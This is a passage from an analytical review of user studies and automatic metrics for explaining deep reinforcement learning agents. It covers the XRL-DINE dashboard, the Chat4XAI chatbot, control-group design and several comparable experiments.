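The complaints are more informative because they concern things participants had just tried to do. The statement about learning to operate the dashboard was rated negatively by 31% of participants. More than a quarter reported difficulty understanding the visualisation or getting the dashboard to do what they wanted, and several criticised the visualisation again in their written comments. This fits the task scores, where a third of participants got everything right and the others each made several mistakes. Engineers might overcome these problems with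 weekly use, but the study covers only their first session.

Metzger and colleagues write that every statement received at least 57% positive ratings, but then the average for ease of use could not be 53%, so one of the reported figures must be wrong. Perhaps the 57% applies only to the statements about usefulness.

### The argument against a control group

In 2023, Metzger and colleagues chose not to use a control group. They had built XRL-DINE because they believed engineers can't understand a deep RL agent's decisions without additional support. They reasoned that participants without the dashboard would have had no realistic chance of solving the tasks except by guessing, so a comparison with such a group "would only measure the degree of unfairness".

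They instead compared their participants' scores with those from random answers, using the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks the scores from two groups together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. The effect size, where 0 means no difference and 1 is the maximum, was 0.82 overall and 0.92 for the 22 people who passed every comprehension check. Differences this large would almost never arise by chance.

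Their argument is partly right. Suppose participants must say how often the agent adapted the system between two time steps. Someone with no record of the agent's actions can only guess, so outperforming that person would be weak evidence of XRL-DINE's value. A plain list of the agent's actions would work just as well for this task.

But the argument assumes that people know nothing useful without the dashboard, which is unlikely to be true of every task. For example, anyone who knows that servers cost money can answer this invented question on the third topic: "Which goal would removing a server have served?" Participants had also read a list of the agent's goals and the typical effects of its actions. Metzger and colleagues write that the alternatives in this scenario are what someone with domain knowledge may expect, and that removing servers intuitively lowers costs.

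Suppose people without the dashboard would score 70% on the three tasks about goals, using background knowledge, and 21% on the other five. Their average would be 39%, and the dashboard's advantage would be 37 percentage points, compared with 55 if the baseline is random guessing.

Background knowledge could also push people below the chance level. When traffic rises, most engineers would expect a controller to add servers, but this agent went from ten servers to eight and cut the optional content. People asked about that response without the dashboard might do worse than random guessing. The true baseline could therefore be higher or lower than 21%, and it probably differs from task to task.

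The comparison with random answers shows that participants weren't just guessing, and Metzger and colleagues also use it for that purpose. It can't separate what people learned from the dashboard from what they learned from the instructions or already knew. Their conclusion that XRL-DINE "helps" engineers understand the agent needs that separation, because it means that engineers understand the agent better with XRL-DINE than without it.

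### What a fair comparison would look like

A control group is meant to measure what people lose when they don't get the explanation, so unfairness is a strange objection to one. Deciding what to give them instead is a more serious problem.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) offers a practical study design. Participants watched three agents play the video game Amidar, either with or without explanations. They then looked at 36 still images from the game and predicted how well each agent would do. The control group had a simpler interface but also watched the agents play, which gave its members a basis for their predictions. Comparing the two groups can therefore isolate the effect of the explanations.

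A control group for XRL-DINE could similarly see the curves of the system's state and the list of the agent's actions, but no reward channels, flagged alternatives or dominance bars. This group might do nearly as well as the other participants on tasks about the system's state, which depend largely on what the agent did. If it did much worse on tasks about decisions, that would be good evidence that the parts of the dashboard explaining the agent's reasons help users.

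The study would be closer to a developer's real situation if both groups also had the reward function, but the tasks would have to change because the weights would reveal some of the answers about goals. Metzger and colleagues mention another possible follow-up, comparing XRL-DINE with the two techniques it combines, reward decomposition and interestingness elements. That comparison would help an engineer who already has one of these techniques decide whether she needs the other.

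### The 2024 version

In the journal version, Metzger and colleagues used a control group, which they had argued against a year earlier. They divided 73 software engineers into a treatment group with access to XRL-DINE and a control group without it. This resolves the main objection to the first design, because the control group's score can replace the 21% chance level as the baseline.

The abstract contains no scores or group sizes. It also doesn't specify whether the 73 participants include the 54 from 2023, so one can't infer the size of the control group by subtracting 54 from 73. The 76% and 82% figures come from the 2023 preprint and shouldn't be quoted as results of the controlled study.

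The abstract also leaves out what information the control group had, which affects how to interpret any difference between the groups. If these participants had only a written description, a large difference would show that people need some record of what the agent did. If they could see the agent's actions and the state of the system, the same difference would be much stronger evidence for XRL-DINE's explanations. Scores for individual tasks matter too, because a control group that averages 40% might score 40% on every task, or it might answer the questions about goals easily and guess at the others.

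Metzger and colleagues also asked participants how confident they were in their answers. When debugging, an engineer who is confident in a wrong answer may change a reward function that was fine, while one who is unsure will probably look again. The dashboard could raise confidence more than accuracy, and a control group makes it possible to check whether it does.

The results from Ms. Pac-Man suggest that the relation between participants' confidence and accuracy depends on the kind of explanation. When Towers and colleagues showed people a video of the agent in a similar situation, accuracy increased with each step up the confidence scale. With a written description of the agent's next action, accuracy fell as confidence rose. Researchers therefore have to test whether confidence indicates accuracy separately for each kind of explanation, including XRL-DINE.

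The last addition is an analysis of which parts of the dashboard people used. Participants in 2023 also ticked the parts they had used after each task, but the preprint contains no results from this. Such data could help separate the dashboard's effect from that of background knowledge. If most people who correctly explained a decision had used the dominance bars, the bars probably contributed to their answers. If many people identified the agent's goals without using any display of the reward channels, they were probably relying on the instructions or on common sense. Ticked boxes are weak evidence by themselves, because someone may look at a chart only after settling on an answer, or tick it because it seems like the one they should have used. They are more convincing alongside the control group's scores, which show how well people answer the same question without the dashboard.

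## Chat4XAI and the comparison of its answers with engineers' answers

Engineers who use XRL-DINE have to find the right time step and interpret the charts themselves. With Chat4XAI, they can type a question about the agent and get an answer in words. Metzger, Bartel and Laufer (2023), in *An AI Chatbot for Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Service-oriented Systems*, describe a prototype that uses OpenAI's ChatGPT API. They evaluated the fidelity and stability of its explanations on an example adaptive service. The abstract contains no scores for either measure and mentions no test on people.

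The chatbot's share of correct answers measures how often its explanations are accurate. It isn't comparable with the engineers' 76% in the dashboard study, which the paper cites, because that figure measures how often people understood the explanations they were given.

Paluno, the university's software institute, announced the chatbot in *Chat4XAI Explains Deep Reinforcement Learning Decisions* (2023) as a tool for both developers and users of such services. Metzger, Bartel and Laufer cite earlier work reporting that explanations in words are easier for non-technical people to understand, more readily accepted by users, and more efficient. These benefits are good reasons to build a chatbot, but they are not findings about Chat4XAI itself.

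### How a question becomes an answer

Older dialogue systems could answer only questions their developers had foreseen, so someone had to collect likely questions and write the answers in advance. A language model removes this work and lets engineers phrase questions however they like.

A general-purpose language model has no information about a particular web-server agent, so the chatbot has to put data about the agent into the prompt, the text that the model receives. According to Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, Chat4XAI uses the output of the XRL-DINE dashboard for this. The chatbot therefore has the dashboard's limits. For example, the dashboard does not show which aspects of the system's state led to a decision.

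Ameur, Brik and Ksentini describe another part of Chat4XAI, the "Question Analyzer", in *Leveraging LLMs to eXplain DRL Decisions for Transparent 6G Network Slicing*. The analyzer uses the language model to identify what type of explanation the user wants and which time step the question is about. A local explanation covers a single decision, and a global one covers a longer period.

For example, answering "Why didn't the agent add a server at T+13?" requires a local explanation of that step, so the model needs the step's action values. If these were the invented values from the worked decision, a good answer would be that another server would have gained 1 point on revenue but lost 1 on user satisfaction and 1 on running costs.

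An engineer might instead type "Why did it stop adding servers?" without giving a time step. Ameur and colleagues warn that unclear questions can mislead the model at this stage. If the model picks the wrong step, the engineer may get an accurate explanation of a decision she didn't ask about. This is less likely with the dashboard, where she clicks on the step herself.

*TalkToAgent* has a similar stage, in which language models match each question to a suitable explanation tool. The system did this with high accuracy for an agent that controls liquid levels in four connected tanks. But choosing the right tool doesn't guarantee a correct answer. If a chatbot identifies the right decision 95% of the time and explains it correctly 90% of those times, only about 86% of its answers will correctly explain the right decision.

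Ameur and colleagues avoid the guesswork by having users follow a template. Their agent decides which requests a mobile operator should accept for "network slices", which are virtual networks that share physical equipment. Users give their role, such as engineer or manager, and technical users also choose between a local and a global explanation. The software builds a prompt from an expert-written description of the network, the user's question, and a file that breaks down the agent's reward into factors such as operating time and bandwidth costs.

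Somebody has to write the templates, which brings back some of the work that Chat4XAI was meant to eliminate. A breakdown of the reward also can't answer some of the template questions, such as what the sample size of the training data was or what would have happened with a different input. Unless the experts' description covers them, the model has to guess.

### Accurate answers and repeatable answers

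Language models can hallucinate, meaning they produce fluent text that doesn't match their input. In this setting, hallucination is a failure of fidelity. For example, the chatbot might tell an engineer that adding a server would have saved money, which sounds plausible but contradicts the agent's own values.

Technical experts from a 5G test facility at EURECOM, the French institute where Ameur works, looked for such errors in the network-slicing chatbot's answers. They found 15 hallucinations in 200 queries when users chose questions from the template bank, and 30 when users wrote their own. If users also wrote 200 queries, the error rate doubled from 7.5% to 15%. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is several generations old, so current models would probably make fewer errors. The finding that users' own questions led to more errors is more likely to apply to current models than the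 exact rates are.

Stability, or whether the chatbot repeats its explanation when asked again, depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how random a language model's output is. At a temperature of 0, a model gives nearly the same text every time, so its answers are stable whether or not they are right. For example, an engineer might ask ten times which action came second in the worked decision, where the correct answer is "add server". A chatbot that answers "remove server" every time is perfectly stable but always wrong. One that answers "add server" seven times and "remove server" three times is less stable but right 70% of the time.

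Stability is still worth measuring because an engineer normally asks once and can't tell whether she got one of the seven right answers or one of the three wrong ones. Asking again would reveal the second chatbot's problem but not the first's.

Ameur and colleagues use "stability" differently, to mean that an explanation system gives similar explanations for similar situations. They would test this by changing the input slightly. Such a test can penalise a faithful chatbot. In the worked decision, "no change" beats "add server" by one point. If the revenue value of adding a server rises from 3 to 4.1, the agent adds a server, and the explanation ought to change too. The test is therefore meaningful only for small changes that don't alter the agent's reasons.

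Ameur and colleagues also found that when users wrote their own questions, stability improved as the temperature went up. They suggest that the model explores a more diverse set of responses at higher temperatures, but more diverse responses should make the explanations less stable. They give no formula for the stability score, so it is hard to know what improved.

An explanation can be bad even if it matches all the data. For example, the worked decision could be explained as "The agent made no change because user satisfaction contributed 8 of the 11.5 points." Both numbers are right, but the answer leaves out running costs, which were the deciding factor.

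Belouadah and colleagues scored explanations on soundness, or logical consistency, and fidelity, or agreement with a list of how strongly each input, such as speed or angle, had influenced the agent's decision. Their agents balanced a pole on a cart and landed a simulated spacecraft. When the language models only reasoned step by step before answering, they often made errors in their reasoning, even though the prompt contained the list of influences. Having a model criticise and revise its explanations raised soundness by an average of 23% and fidelity by 17% for larger models. Extra training on good explanations worked better for smaller models, raising soundness by 58% and fidelity by 52%.

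A chatbot's multiple-choice score would not capture much of this. The model can choose "add server" as the second-best action but give a muddled reason, and the engineer has to work with that reason.

### From an accurate answer to an engineer who understands it

When an engineer answers a question from the dashboard, her answer depends on how the dashboard presents the agent's data and on how well she understands it. The chatbot's score measures whether the text it produces is correct, but not whether a person reading that text would understand it.

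A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. Imagine a chatbot that answers 95% of questions correctly, and suppose that engineers understand 70% of its correct answers. On the other 30% they guess, with the 21% success rate of the dashboard study, and when the chatbot is wrong they follow it and get the question wrong. Their correct-answer rate is then:

$$0.95 \times (0.70 + 0.30 \times 0.21) \approx 0.72$$

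That is below the 76% that engineers scored with the dashboard, even though the chatbot scored 19 percentage points higher than they did. The 70% is invented, and the true figure could well be higher. But it can't be inferred from a chatbot's score, because a chatbot could score 100% with answers so long or so full of jargon that nobody learns anything from them.

If engineers have the chatbot open during the test, they can paste in each question and copy the answer. They would then score as well as the chatbot without understanding the agent.

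### Can language models work out what an agent is doing?

Chat4XAI's language model gets data that XRL-DINE has already prepared. To answer most questions about a past decision, it only has to find the right numbers and compare them. That isn't enough for a follow-up such as "What would the agent do if traffic doubled?", because the answer isn't in the data.

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Mental Modeling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models*, tested whether language models can understand agents without such preparation. They gave each model a task description and a record of an agent's recent observations, actions and rewards. The models had to predict the agent's next action, work out which action had led from one state to the next, predict the state that an action would produce, and reconstruct the state before an action. Lu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and the 8-billion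 and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3 on about 2,000 samples from seven tasks.

The models did better than guessing in MountainCar, where the agent chooses among three actions to drive an underpowered car up a hill. They did worse on harder tasks, such as controlling a robot arm that picks up objects. Lu and colleagues conclude that the models could not yet fully understand agents from such records alone. This finding is specific to 2024, since all three models are now far behind the best available.

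Lu and colleagues checked the models' reasoning by hand over 50 steps of MountainCar. The small Llama model misunderstood the task 30 times and made 25 mathematical errors, compared with 9 and 2 for GPT-3.5. Yet in some tasks the small model predicted individual parts of the next state as well as GPT-3.5 or better. Predicting what an action will do and understanding why the agent chose it seem to be partly separate abilities, and a chatbot needs both to answer an engineer's "what if" question.

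Lu and colleagues suspect that the models did well in MountainCar partly because they already knew about cars and hills. The same problem came up with engineers, who may know that fewer servers cost less without looking at a dashboard. Tests of chatbots therefore need a control condition, just as tests of people do. Researchers can ask the chatbot the same questions with XRL-DINE's data removed from the prompt. If it answers 60% correctly without the data and 90% with them, the data account for the difference of 30 percentage points, and general knowledge could account for the rest.

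This control is easier to run on a chatbot than on people. A person who has seen the dashboard can't forget it, so researchers need a separate control group. With a chatbot, researchers can start a new conversation that carries nothing over from the last one.

### What has to match

A chatbot's correct-answer rate can be compared with the engineers' rate only if both come from the same test, which is harder to arrange than it sounds.

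The chatbot and the engineers must answer the same questions for their scores to be comparable. In the dashboard study, engineers averaged 87% on the four easiest tasks and 64% on the four hardest. A chatbot that scored 80% would therefore look worse than the engineers if it had answered only the easy tasks and much better if it had answered only the hard ones.

The answer format and the chance level must match as well. The engineers picked from a list of options in random order and would have got 21% right by guessing. Correcting for this lowers their score from 76% to 70%. A chatbot normally writes free text, where a lucky guess is much less likely, so its 76% would be a better result than theirs. The fairest solution is to give the chatbot the same options, also in random order in case it favours the first one.

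The format of a question can greatly affect how often a language model answers correctly. In one of Lu and colleagues' tasks, an agent swings a pendulum by applying a force of any size within a range. When the models had to say which of several intervals the agent's next force would fall into, the small Llama model was right at most 11% of the time and GPT-3.5 39%. When they could give a number instead, the figures rose to 48% and 57%. Lu and colleagues suggest that sorting a number into an interval takes extra mathematical skill. The difference may also depend partly on how close a number had to be to count as correct.

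The information given to the engineers and the chatbot is probably the hardest thing to match. Engineers had to estimate the heights of coloured bars by eye, but a prompt can contain the exact values, and subtracting them is easier than comparing two columns visually. If the prompt also includes XRL-DINE's ready-made sentences about flagged decisions, the model may only have to repeat one of them. The prompt would also have to leave out the reward function, which Metzger and colleagues didn't show the engineers.

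Engineers have the advantage of seeing at a glance that traffic rose and then levelled off, which a model has to work out from a column of numbers. Lu and colleagues found that longer records of the agent's behaviour generally improved the models' predictions up to a point, after which more data could make them worse. Numbering the entries also helped in most tasks. A researcher could therefore raise or lower a chatbot's score just by changing how the prompt presents the data.

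One remedy is to test both engineers and chatbots on both kinds of data. Some engineers would get the dashboard and others a table of its numbers, and a chatbot that accepts images would get either the same table or a screenshot of the dashboard. If engineers given the table do as well as the chatbot, the chatbot's apparent advantage came from having the numbers.

The answer key also has to be the same. Lu and colleagues showed each model a possible next action in MountainCar and asked it to judge whether the agent would take it. An automatic check then compared the judgements with the agent's real action, and a human reviewer independently decided whether they were right.

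| Model | Correct according to the reviewer | Correct according to the agent's action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 67% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 40% | 52% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 67% | 65% |

The scores differ because the agent sometimes acted illogically. The reviewer marked such actions as wrong, while the automatic check treated whatever the agent did as correct. The top two models swap places between the two methods, although Lu and colleagues write that both rank the models consistently. With only 50 steps, GPT-3.5's lead under the automatic check amounts to about one answer, so the swap means little. The small model's 12-point difference is more worrying. Comparing an engineer's score under one method with a chatbot's score under the other would be a mistake.

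For explaining an agent, the automatic key is the right one, even when the agent acted illogically.

Free-text answers also need a grader. Belouadah and colleagues compared human graders with a language model that scored the same explanations. The two had a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good enough for comparing many explanations with little effort, but less reassuring for comparing people with chatbots, because a grader may score a fluent paragraph higher than an engineer's hasty note that is equally correct. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the wording of an answer can't affect its score.

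Even if all this matches, 54 runs of one chatbot are not equivalent to 54 engineers. The engineers gave between zero and eight correct answers, while a chatbot that always got the same one question wrong would score 87.5% in every run. Repeating the questions would show how stable the chatbot's answers are, but eight questions are very few, and repeating them wouldn't make them more representative of what engineers ask.

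### Why the comparison is still useful

A well-matched comparison would show whether the chatbot can extract what people extract from the same data, which is worth knowing before involving readers. If engineers answer 76% of questions correctly with the dashboard and the chatbot answers 50% correctly from the same information, an engineer who relied on the chatbot would probably do worse. The developers could run this comparison in an afternoon, without recruiting anybody.

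A chatbot would have to pass the test to be useful, but passing would not be enough.

Comparing chatbots with engineers task by task is more informative than comparing their averages. Engineers did worst on task 4, with 61% correct, and best on task 3, with 94%. If two chatbots each get seven of the eight tasks right, but one fails task 3 and the other fails task 4, their averages are identical. The one that fails task 3 can still help with the questions that engineers struggle with, and most engineers could notice its mistake. The other gives a wrong answer to the question where engineers are least able to catch it.

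Some researchers want to use language models in place of human participants. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024) describes an attempt to replicate a user study of two explanation styles this way. In the paper's example, a hospital develops software to find brain cancer in scans. Language models would check the software's explanations first, so that doctors spend less time on bad ones.

A high score can be a drawback in a model that stands in for engineers, because a useful stand-in would have to do poorly on the same tasks and misread the same charts. A model that gets all eight tasks right would wrongly suggest that no part of the dashboard is confusing, even though many engineers got task 4 wrong. Researchers should therefore check whether the model's errors resemble people's, which comparing averages can't show.

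### An experiment with four groups

Most teams that run an RL agent would want to know which tool best helps their engineers understand it. To find out, researchers could randomly assign engineers to use the dashboard, the chatbot, both, or neither. Engineers with neither tool would still see the system's state and the agent's actions. The dashboard and the chatbot would use the same XRL-DINE data.

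Everyone would spend the same amount of time studying the agent. The researchers would then take the tools away, so that nobody could copy the chatbot's answers, and ask about decisions that nobody had seen during the study period. They should ask for the reason behind some decisions and for predictions of others. A few questions could involve an agent with a mistyped reward weight, to see who can find the fault.

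Here is what the results might look like, with invented numbers:

| Group | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Neither | 40% |
| Dashboard only | 60% |
| Chatbot only | 55% |
| Both | 65% |

Used alone, the dashboard adds 20 percentage points and the chatbot adds 15. The group with both scores 65%, rather than the 75% it would score if the benefits added up, so a team that already has the dashboard would gain only 5 points from the chatbot. A team with neither tool would do better to start with the dashboard. A study that compared the chatbot only with no explanation would find a 15-point benefit, which would lead a team with a dashboard to expect too much from the chatbot. The group with both tools could even do worse than the group with only the dashboard if people stopped studying the charts because asking was easier.

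One objection to this design is that engineers can use their tools at work. An unaided test measures what they have learned, but a developer may care more about whether she can find a fault with the chatbot's help. Researchers could add a second round in which everybody gets the tools back. They should include some deliberately wrong chatbot answers in that round and count how many people accept them.

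The closest existing experiment gives good reason to expect trouble here. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy. They first decided alone and then saw an AI's advice, which they could explore through a dashboard or a conversation. Both used the same explanation methods, such as a chart of the most important facts about the applicant and the smallest change that would reverse the AI's prediction. In one version of the conversation, people chose from prepared questions, and in another they could ask a language model their own.

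Conversation improved people's understanding only slightly compared with the dashboard. Users of both followed the AI's advice when they shouldn't have, and the language model made this worse. He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people who have explored an explanation think they understand the system better than they do. The study was quite different from debugging an RL agent, since the participants weren't engineers and the AI made single predictions with no long-term plan, but engineers could fall for the same illusion.

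There is also a precedent for testing a group with both tools. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues tested 85 healthcare practitioners who examined chest X-rays with an AI's help. The explanations were heat maps on the image, text, or both. Including the combination matters because hospitals and software teams rarely have to choose just one format.

The chatbot group would need closer observation than the others, because what its members see depends on what they ask. Klowait, Erofeeva and colleagues (2024) watched people question a GPT-4 chatbot about an RL simulation. In an interview with TRR 318, a research centre based at Paderborn University, Klowait describes the simulation as a modified computer game in which many cats learn to dodge flying hot dogs. The chatbot worked as an explainer only when participants actively engaged with it.

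In the four-group experiment, some engineers would therefore probably ask one vague question and stop. Researchers might want to exclude them because they hardly used the tool. That would bias the result, because the chatbot group would keep only its most curious members while the other groups kept everybody. The main analysis should include every engineer in the group they were assigned to. Researchers can then use the saved conversations to help explain a low score, by checking whether the chatbot gave wrong answers, people misunderstood correct ones, or they never asked about the decisions that mattered.

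## Other tests of explained agents: finding flaws, comparing formats and measuring without users

In the XRL-DINE study, engineers answered questions about an agent that worked as intended. Developers usually want an explanation because something has gone wrong, so another way to test explanations is to break an agent on purpose and see whether people can use them to find the fault.

### An agent that couldn't see its own ship

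Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, did this with 60 people who weren't experts in machine learning. They trained two agents to play Space Invaders, an arcade game in which a ship at the bottom of the screen shoots at descending aliens. For one agent, they blanked out the ship in the image so that the agent couldn't see where it was. They had first tried other ways of limiting what an agent could see, but an agent that couldn't see half the screen stayed in the other half, which was easy to notice. The agent that couldn't see its ship scored almost as well as the normal one.

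Each explanation was a game screenshot that a neural network had redrawn, changing as little as possible, so that the agent would choose a different action. In the flawed agent's altered screenshots, the ship never moved, because its position did not affect the agent's choices.

Half the participants saw these screenshots. The other half saw "nearest neighbours", real frames, drawn from a stock of 25 million, in which the agent had represented the situation similarly but acted differently. Everyone first watched a video of each agent, said which one had a malfunction, and chose which of four objects it couldn't see. They then went through 20 explained moments and ticked the objects the agent seemed to pay attention to. After seeing a tally of their ticks, they answered both questions again.

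| | Altered screenshots (30 people) | Nearest neighbours (30 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Found the flawed agent, before | 17 (57%) | 19 (63%) |
| Found the flawed agent, after | 27 (90%) | 14 (47%) |
| Named the exact flaw, before | 0 | 0 |
| Named the exact flaw, after | 18 (60%) | 5 (17%) |

Practice can't explain the improvement with altered screenshots, since both groups went through the same steps. The second question also mattered, because before any explanation, 36 of the 60 people picked the right agent but none of them knew what was wrong with it. Guessing would get both answers right one time in eight, or for seven or eight people. People without an explanation did score below chance here, so the videos must have drawn them towards the wrong objects.

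The paper's significance tests are unreliable. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the explanation had no effect. For the rise from 17 to 27, Olson and colleagues give p = 0.0011 in one place and p = 10⁻⁹ in another. They also give p = 0.0009 as evidence that the nearest-neighbour group got better at finding the flawed agent, but that group got worse. Both 0.0011 and 0.0009 come from a chi-square test that treats the first round of answers as fixed expected counts. In the nearest-neighbour group, the test result comes almost entirely from a rise in "can't tell" answers from two to seven.

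Because the same people answered twice, a better test counts only those who changed their answers. With the altered screenshots, three people were not right at the end, so at most three can have switched away from the correct answer. Ten more people must have switched to it than away from it, so between 10 and 13 switched to it. If the explanations had no effect, switches in either direction would be equally likely. If all ten of ten switches were to the correct answer, p = 0.002, and if 13 of 16 were, p = 0.02. The improvement is significant in every possible case, but p cannot be as low as 10⁻⁹.

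The nearest-neighbour group's drop from 19 to 14 is much weaker evidence. Even if five people switched away from the right answer and nobody switched to it, p would be 0.06. The experiment therefore doesn't establish Olson and colleagues' conclusion that giving no explanation is better than giving a bad one, though that may be true.

### Naming the cause of a failure

The strongest recent study of this kind has a control group. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 people to see explanations or not. Everyone watched a simulated robot fail to make coffee in a game world like Minecraft. The recipes included odd ingredients, such as lava, so that common sense about coffee wouldn't help. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had removed, moved or blocked an object, and participants had to work out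 what had happened.

Both groups saw a video and four snapshots of the robot's progress. Next to each snapshot, the 37 people in the explanation group also saw a generated picture of what the world would have had to look like for the robot to act correctly. Singh and colleagues produced these pictures with a network trained on the robot's experience in reverse order to predict each state from the one after it.

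Participants answered by choosing one of four objects and one of four verb phrases, which gives 16 combinations and a chance level of 6%. With explanations, 64.9% of answers were correct, against 26.5% without. The explanation group was no slower, at about three and a half minutes per scenario.

The control group's 26.5% is relevant to the argument over XRL-DINE's missing control group in 2023. If Singh and colleagues had compared their explanations only with random guessing, as that study did, the benefit would have looked like 59 percentage points instead of 38. The baseline also varied a lot between scenarios. When the researchers had removed an essential object, 42% of the control group worked it out, but only 3% (one person) did when the object was non-essential. Explanations raised these figures to 84% and 27%.

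The explanation nearly contains the answer, however. If the expected picture shows a stove where the snapshot shows empty floor, participants can find the cause by spotting the difference. That is a good use of an explanation, but it doesn't require understanding how the agent chooses its actions. Singh and colleagues also made their agents unusually brittle by training them in settings where objects never moved or disappeared. An agent that copes with most changes would fail for subtler reasons, which one picture might not reveal.

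### Important moments and heat maps

In these experiments, the researchers or their software chose which moments to explain. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, tested how much that choice matters. They trained three Pac-Man agents with different reward functions. One earned the normal game score, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one had an extra penalty for getting caught by ghosts. They then showed 133 people a short five-scene video of each agent.

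Half of the participants saw scenes sampled at random from the agent's play. The others saw scenes from an algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which selects moments when the choice of action matters most and skips near-duplicates. It measures importance as the gap between the highest and second-highest action values. An earlier version used the gap between the highest and lowest, but two of the three agents hardly ever tried some of their nine actions, so the lowest values meant little. XRL-DINE's relative bars, which show each action's value relative to that of the worst action, could have the same problem.

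Within each half, about half the people also saw a heat map, a green overlay marking the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent. Participants had to choose up to three objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy. They also compared the agents in pairs and picked the one they would want to play on their behalf, with a 10-cent bonus for each correct choice.

| What participants saw | Better agent chosen (of 3) | Score for naming key objects |
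|---|---|---|
| Random scenes | 1.63 | 1.50 |
| Random scenes with heat maps | 1.95 | 0.73 |
| Important scenes | 2.10 | 2.50 |
| Important scenes with heat maps | 2.13 | 2.55 |

Guessing would get 1.5 of the three comparisons right, so people who saw plain random scenes had learned almost nothing about which agent was better. Without heat maps, important scenes helped on both measures (p = 0.014 for the comparisons and 0.008 for the objects). Heat maps produced no significant improvement on either, though Huber and colleagues report two "marginally significant" benefits. Correct comparisons rose from 1.63 to 1.95 (p = 0.062), and people who saw important scenes described the agents' strategies better when they also had heat maps (p = 0.088).

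Even these p-values overstate the evidence for the heat maps, because the tests were one-sided and checked only for improvement. Two-sided tests, which also check for harm, would roughly double them. The table also shows a sign of harm. When Huber and colleagues added heat maps to random scenes, the score for naming objects fell by about half, from 1.50 to 0.73. The one-sided p-value for that comparison is 0.965, so a test in the opposite direction would give about 0.035.

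Participants mostly ignored the heat maps, mentioning them in fewer than a third of their justifications. In pilot studies, some viewers thought an agent was good if its attention was spread across the screen, because it seemed to be considering more information, when in fact it hadn't yet learned what was important. Participants with AI training did choose the better agent more often with heat maps than without, but there were only four or five of them in each group.

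The answer key for objects could also be wrong. Two of the researchers wrote it before the study, based on what each agent's reward function encouraged. For the power-pill agent, a participant earned one point each for "power pills" and "Pac-Man" and lost a point for any other object. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that an agent rewarded for power pills doesn't necessarily look at them the way a person would, so a participant who read the heat map correctly could lose points.

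Still, the Ms. Pac-Man study by Towers and colleagues, which used the agent's training goal as the answer key, also found that heat maps can mislead. For all four goals, the most common answer among people who saw a heat map was wrong. Participants apparently read the maps consistently, but the objects they considered important differed from those that were important to the network.

### One policy in four formats

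One reason to build a chatbot such as Chat4XAI is that engineers might prefer words to charts. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, compared formats while keeping the content the same. Their agent was a simulated car on a three-lane highway, and its policy was a small decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions leading to an action. Each of 231 people saw the policy as either a tree diagram, a paragraph of text, a simplified and indented text, or a short program.

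Participants watched four eight-second clips and predicted what the car would do next, choosing from five options. They rated their confidence each time. They then received the explanation and predicted the same four clips again. The main measure combines accuracy with confidence:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_{a,i}\,\delta_{a,i} - \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_{b,i}\,\delta_{b,i}$$

Here *δ* is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, *c* is confidence from 0.2 to 1, and the subscripts *a* and *b* stand for after and before the explanation.

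This score can rise even if participants learn nothing. Suppose a participant gets three clips right and one wrong in both rounds, but her confidence in every answer rises from 0.6 to 0.8. Her score then rises from 0.6 × (3 − 1) = 1.2 to 0.8 × (3 − 1) = 1.6. The main result doesn't depend on this weighting. Tambwekar and Gombolay also counted correct predictions without it, and people still did significantly better with the tree than with either text.

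Participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program, and they found the program the hardest to use. Yet the program had a higher combined score than the simplified text. One participant said the program made them second-guess their initial choice.

Only 46 of the 231 participants had any computer science experience, so the average results may not apply to the software engineers that XRL-DINE is meant for. The advantage of trees and programs over the simplified text grew with experience, which suggests that text would suit engineers even less. This is a reason for caution about Chat4XAI, although a chatbot, unlike the text in this study, can answer follow-up questions.

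Tambwekar and Gombolay also varied participants' first impression of the car. Before the task, some saw it reach the finish line and others saw it crash. Seeing the crash worsened participants' attitude towards the agent but had no detectable effect on how well they predicted its behaviour.

Telling people their results before asking for a rating might bring their opinions closer to their performance. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) did this with 20 people, who answered questions about teams of agents using two kinds of summary. The new summaries improved their answers. But such ratings partly repeat the test score, so they can't serve as a separate measure of what people like.

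### Scoring explanations without participants

User studies are slow, and many researchers score explanations by computer instead. Gajcin and colleagues scored explanations from EARL, their library of four counterfactual methods, this way, using 100 decisions by the bike-sharing agent.

Coverage is the share of decisions for which a method finds a similar situation that would have led to a different action, and it was 99% for all four methods. This is less impressive than it sounds because any change of action counted. The agent chooses a station to take bikes from, a station to send them to, and how many to move. A situation in which it would move seven bikes instead of eight counts as a success, even though hardly anyone would ask about such a small difference.

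Plausibility is the share of counterfactuals that obey the basic rules of the task. The three methods that search the simulator necessarily scored 100%, because the simulator only produces situations that can occur. The fourth method, a generative network, broke the rules in 18% of cases. A developer can use the rules to discard those counterfactuals before anyone sees them.

Similarity has two parts. One is the share of features that differ between the original situation and the counterfactual, which ranged from 31% for the best method to 69% for the generative network. Even the best method therefore changed about 12 of the 38 features on average, and a person would have to work out which of those changed the agent's decision. The other part, proximity, measures overall closeness and barely differed between methods, ranging from 0.557 to 0.567. The results table marks higher values as better,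 but the method praised in the text has the lowest score, so either the table or the text must be wrong.

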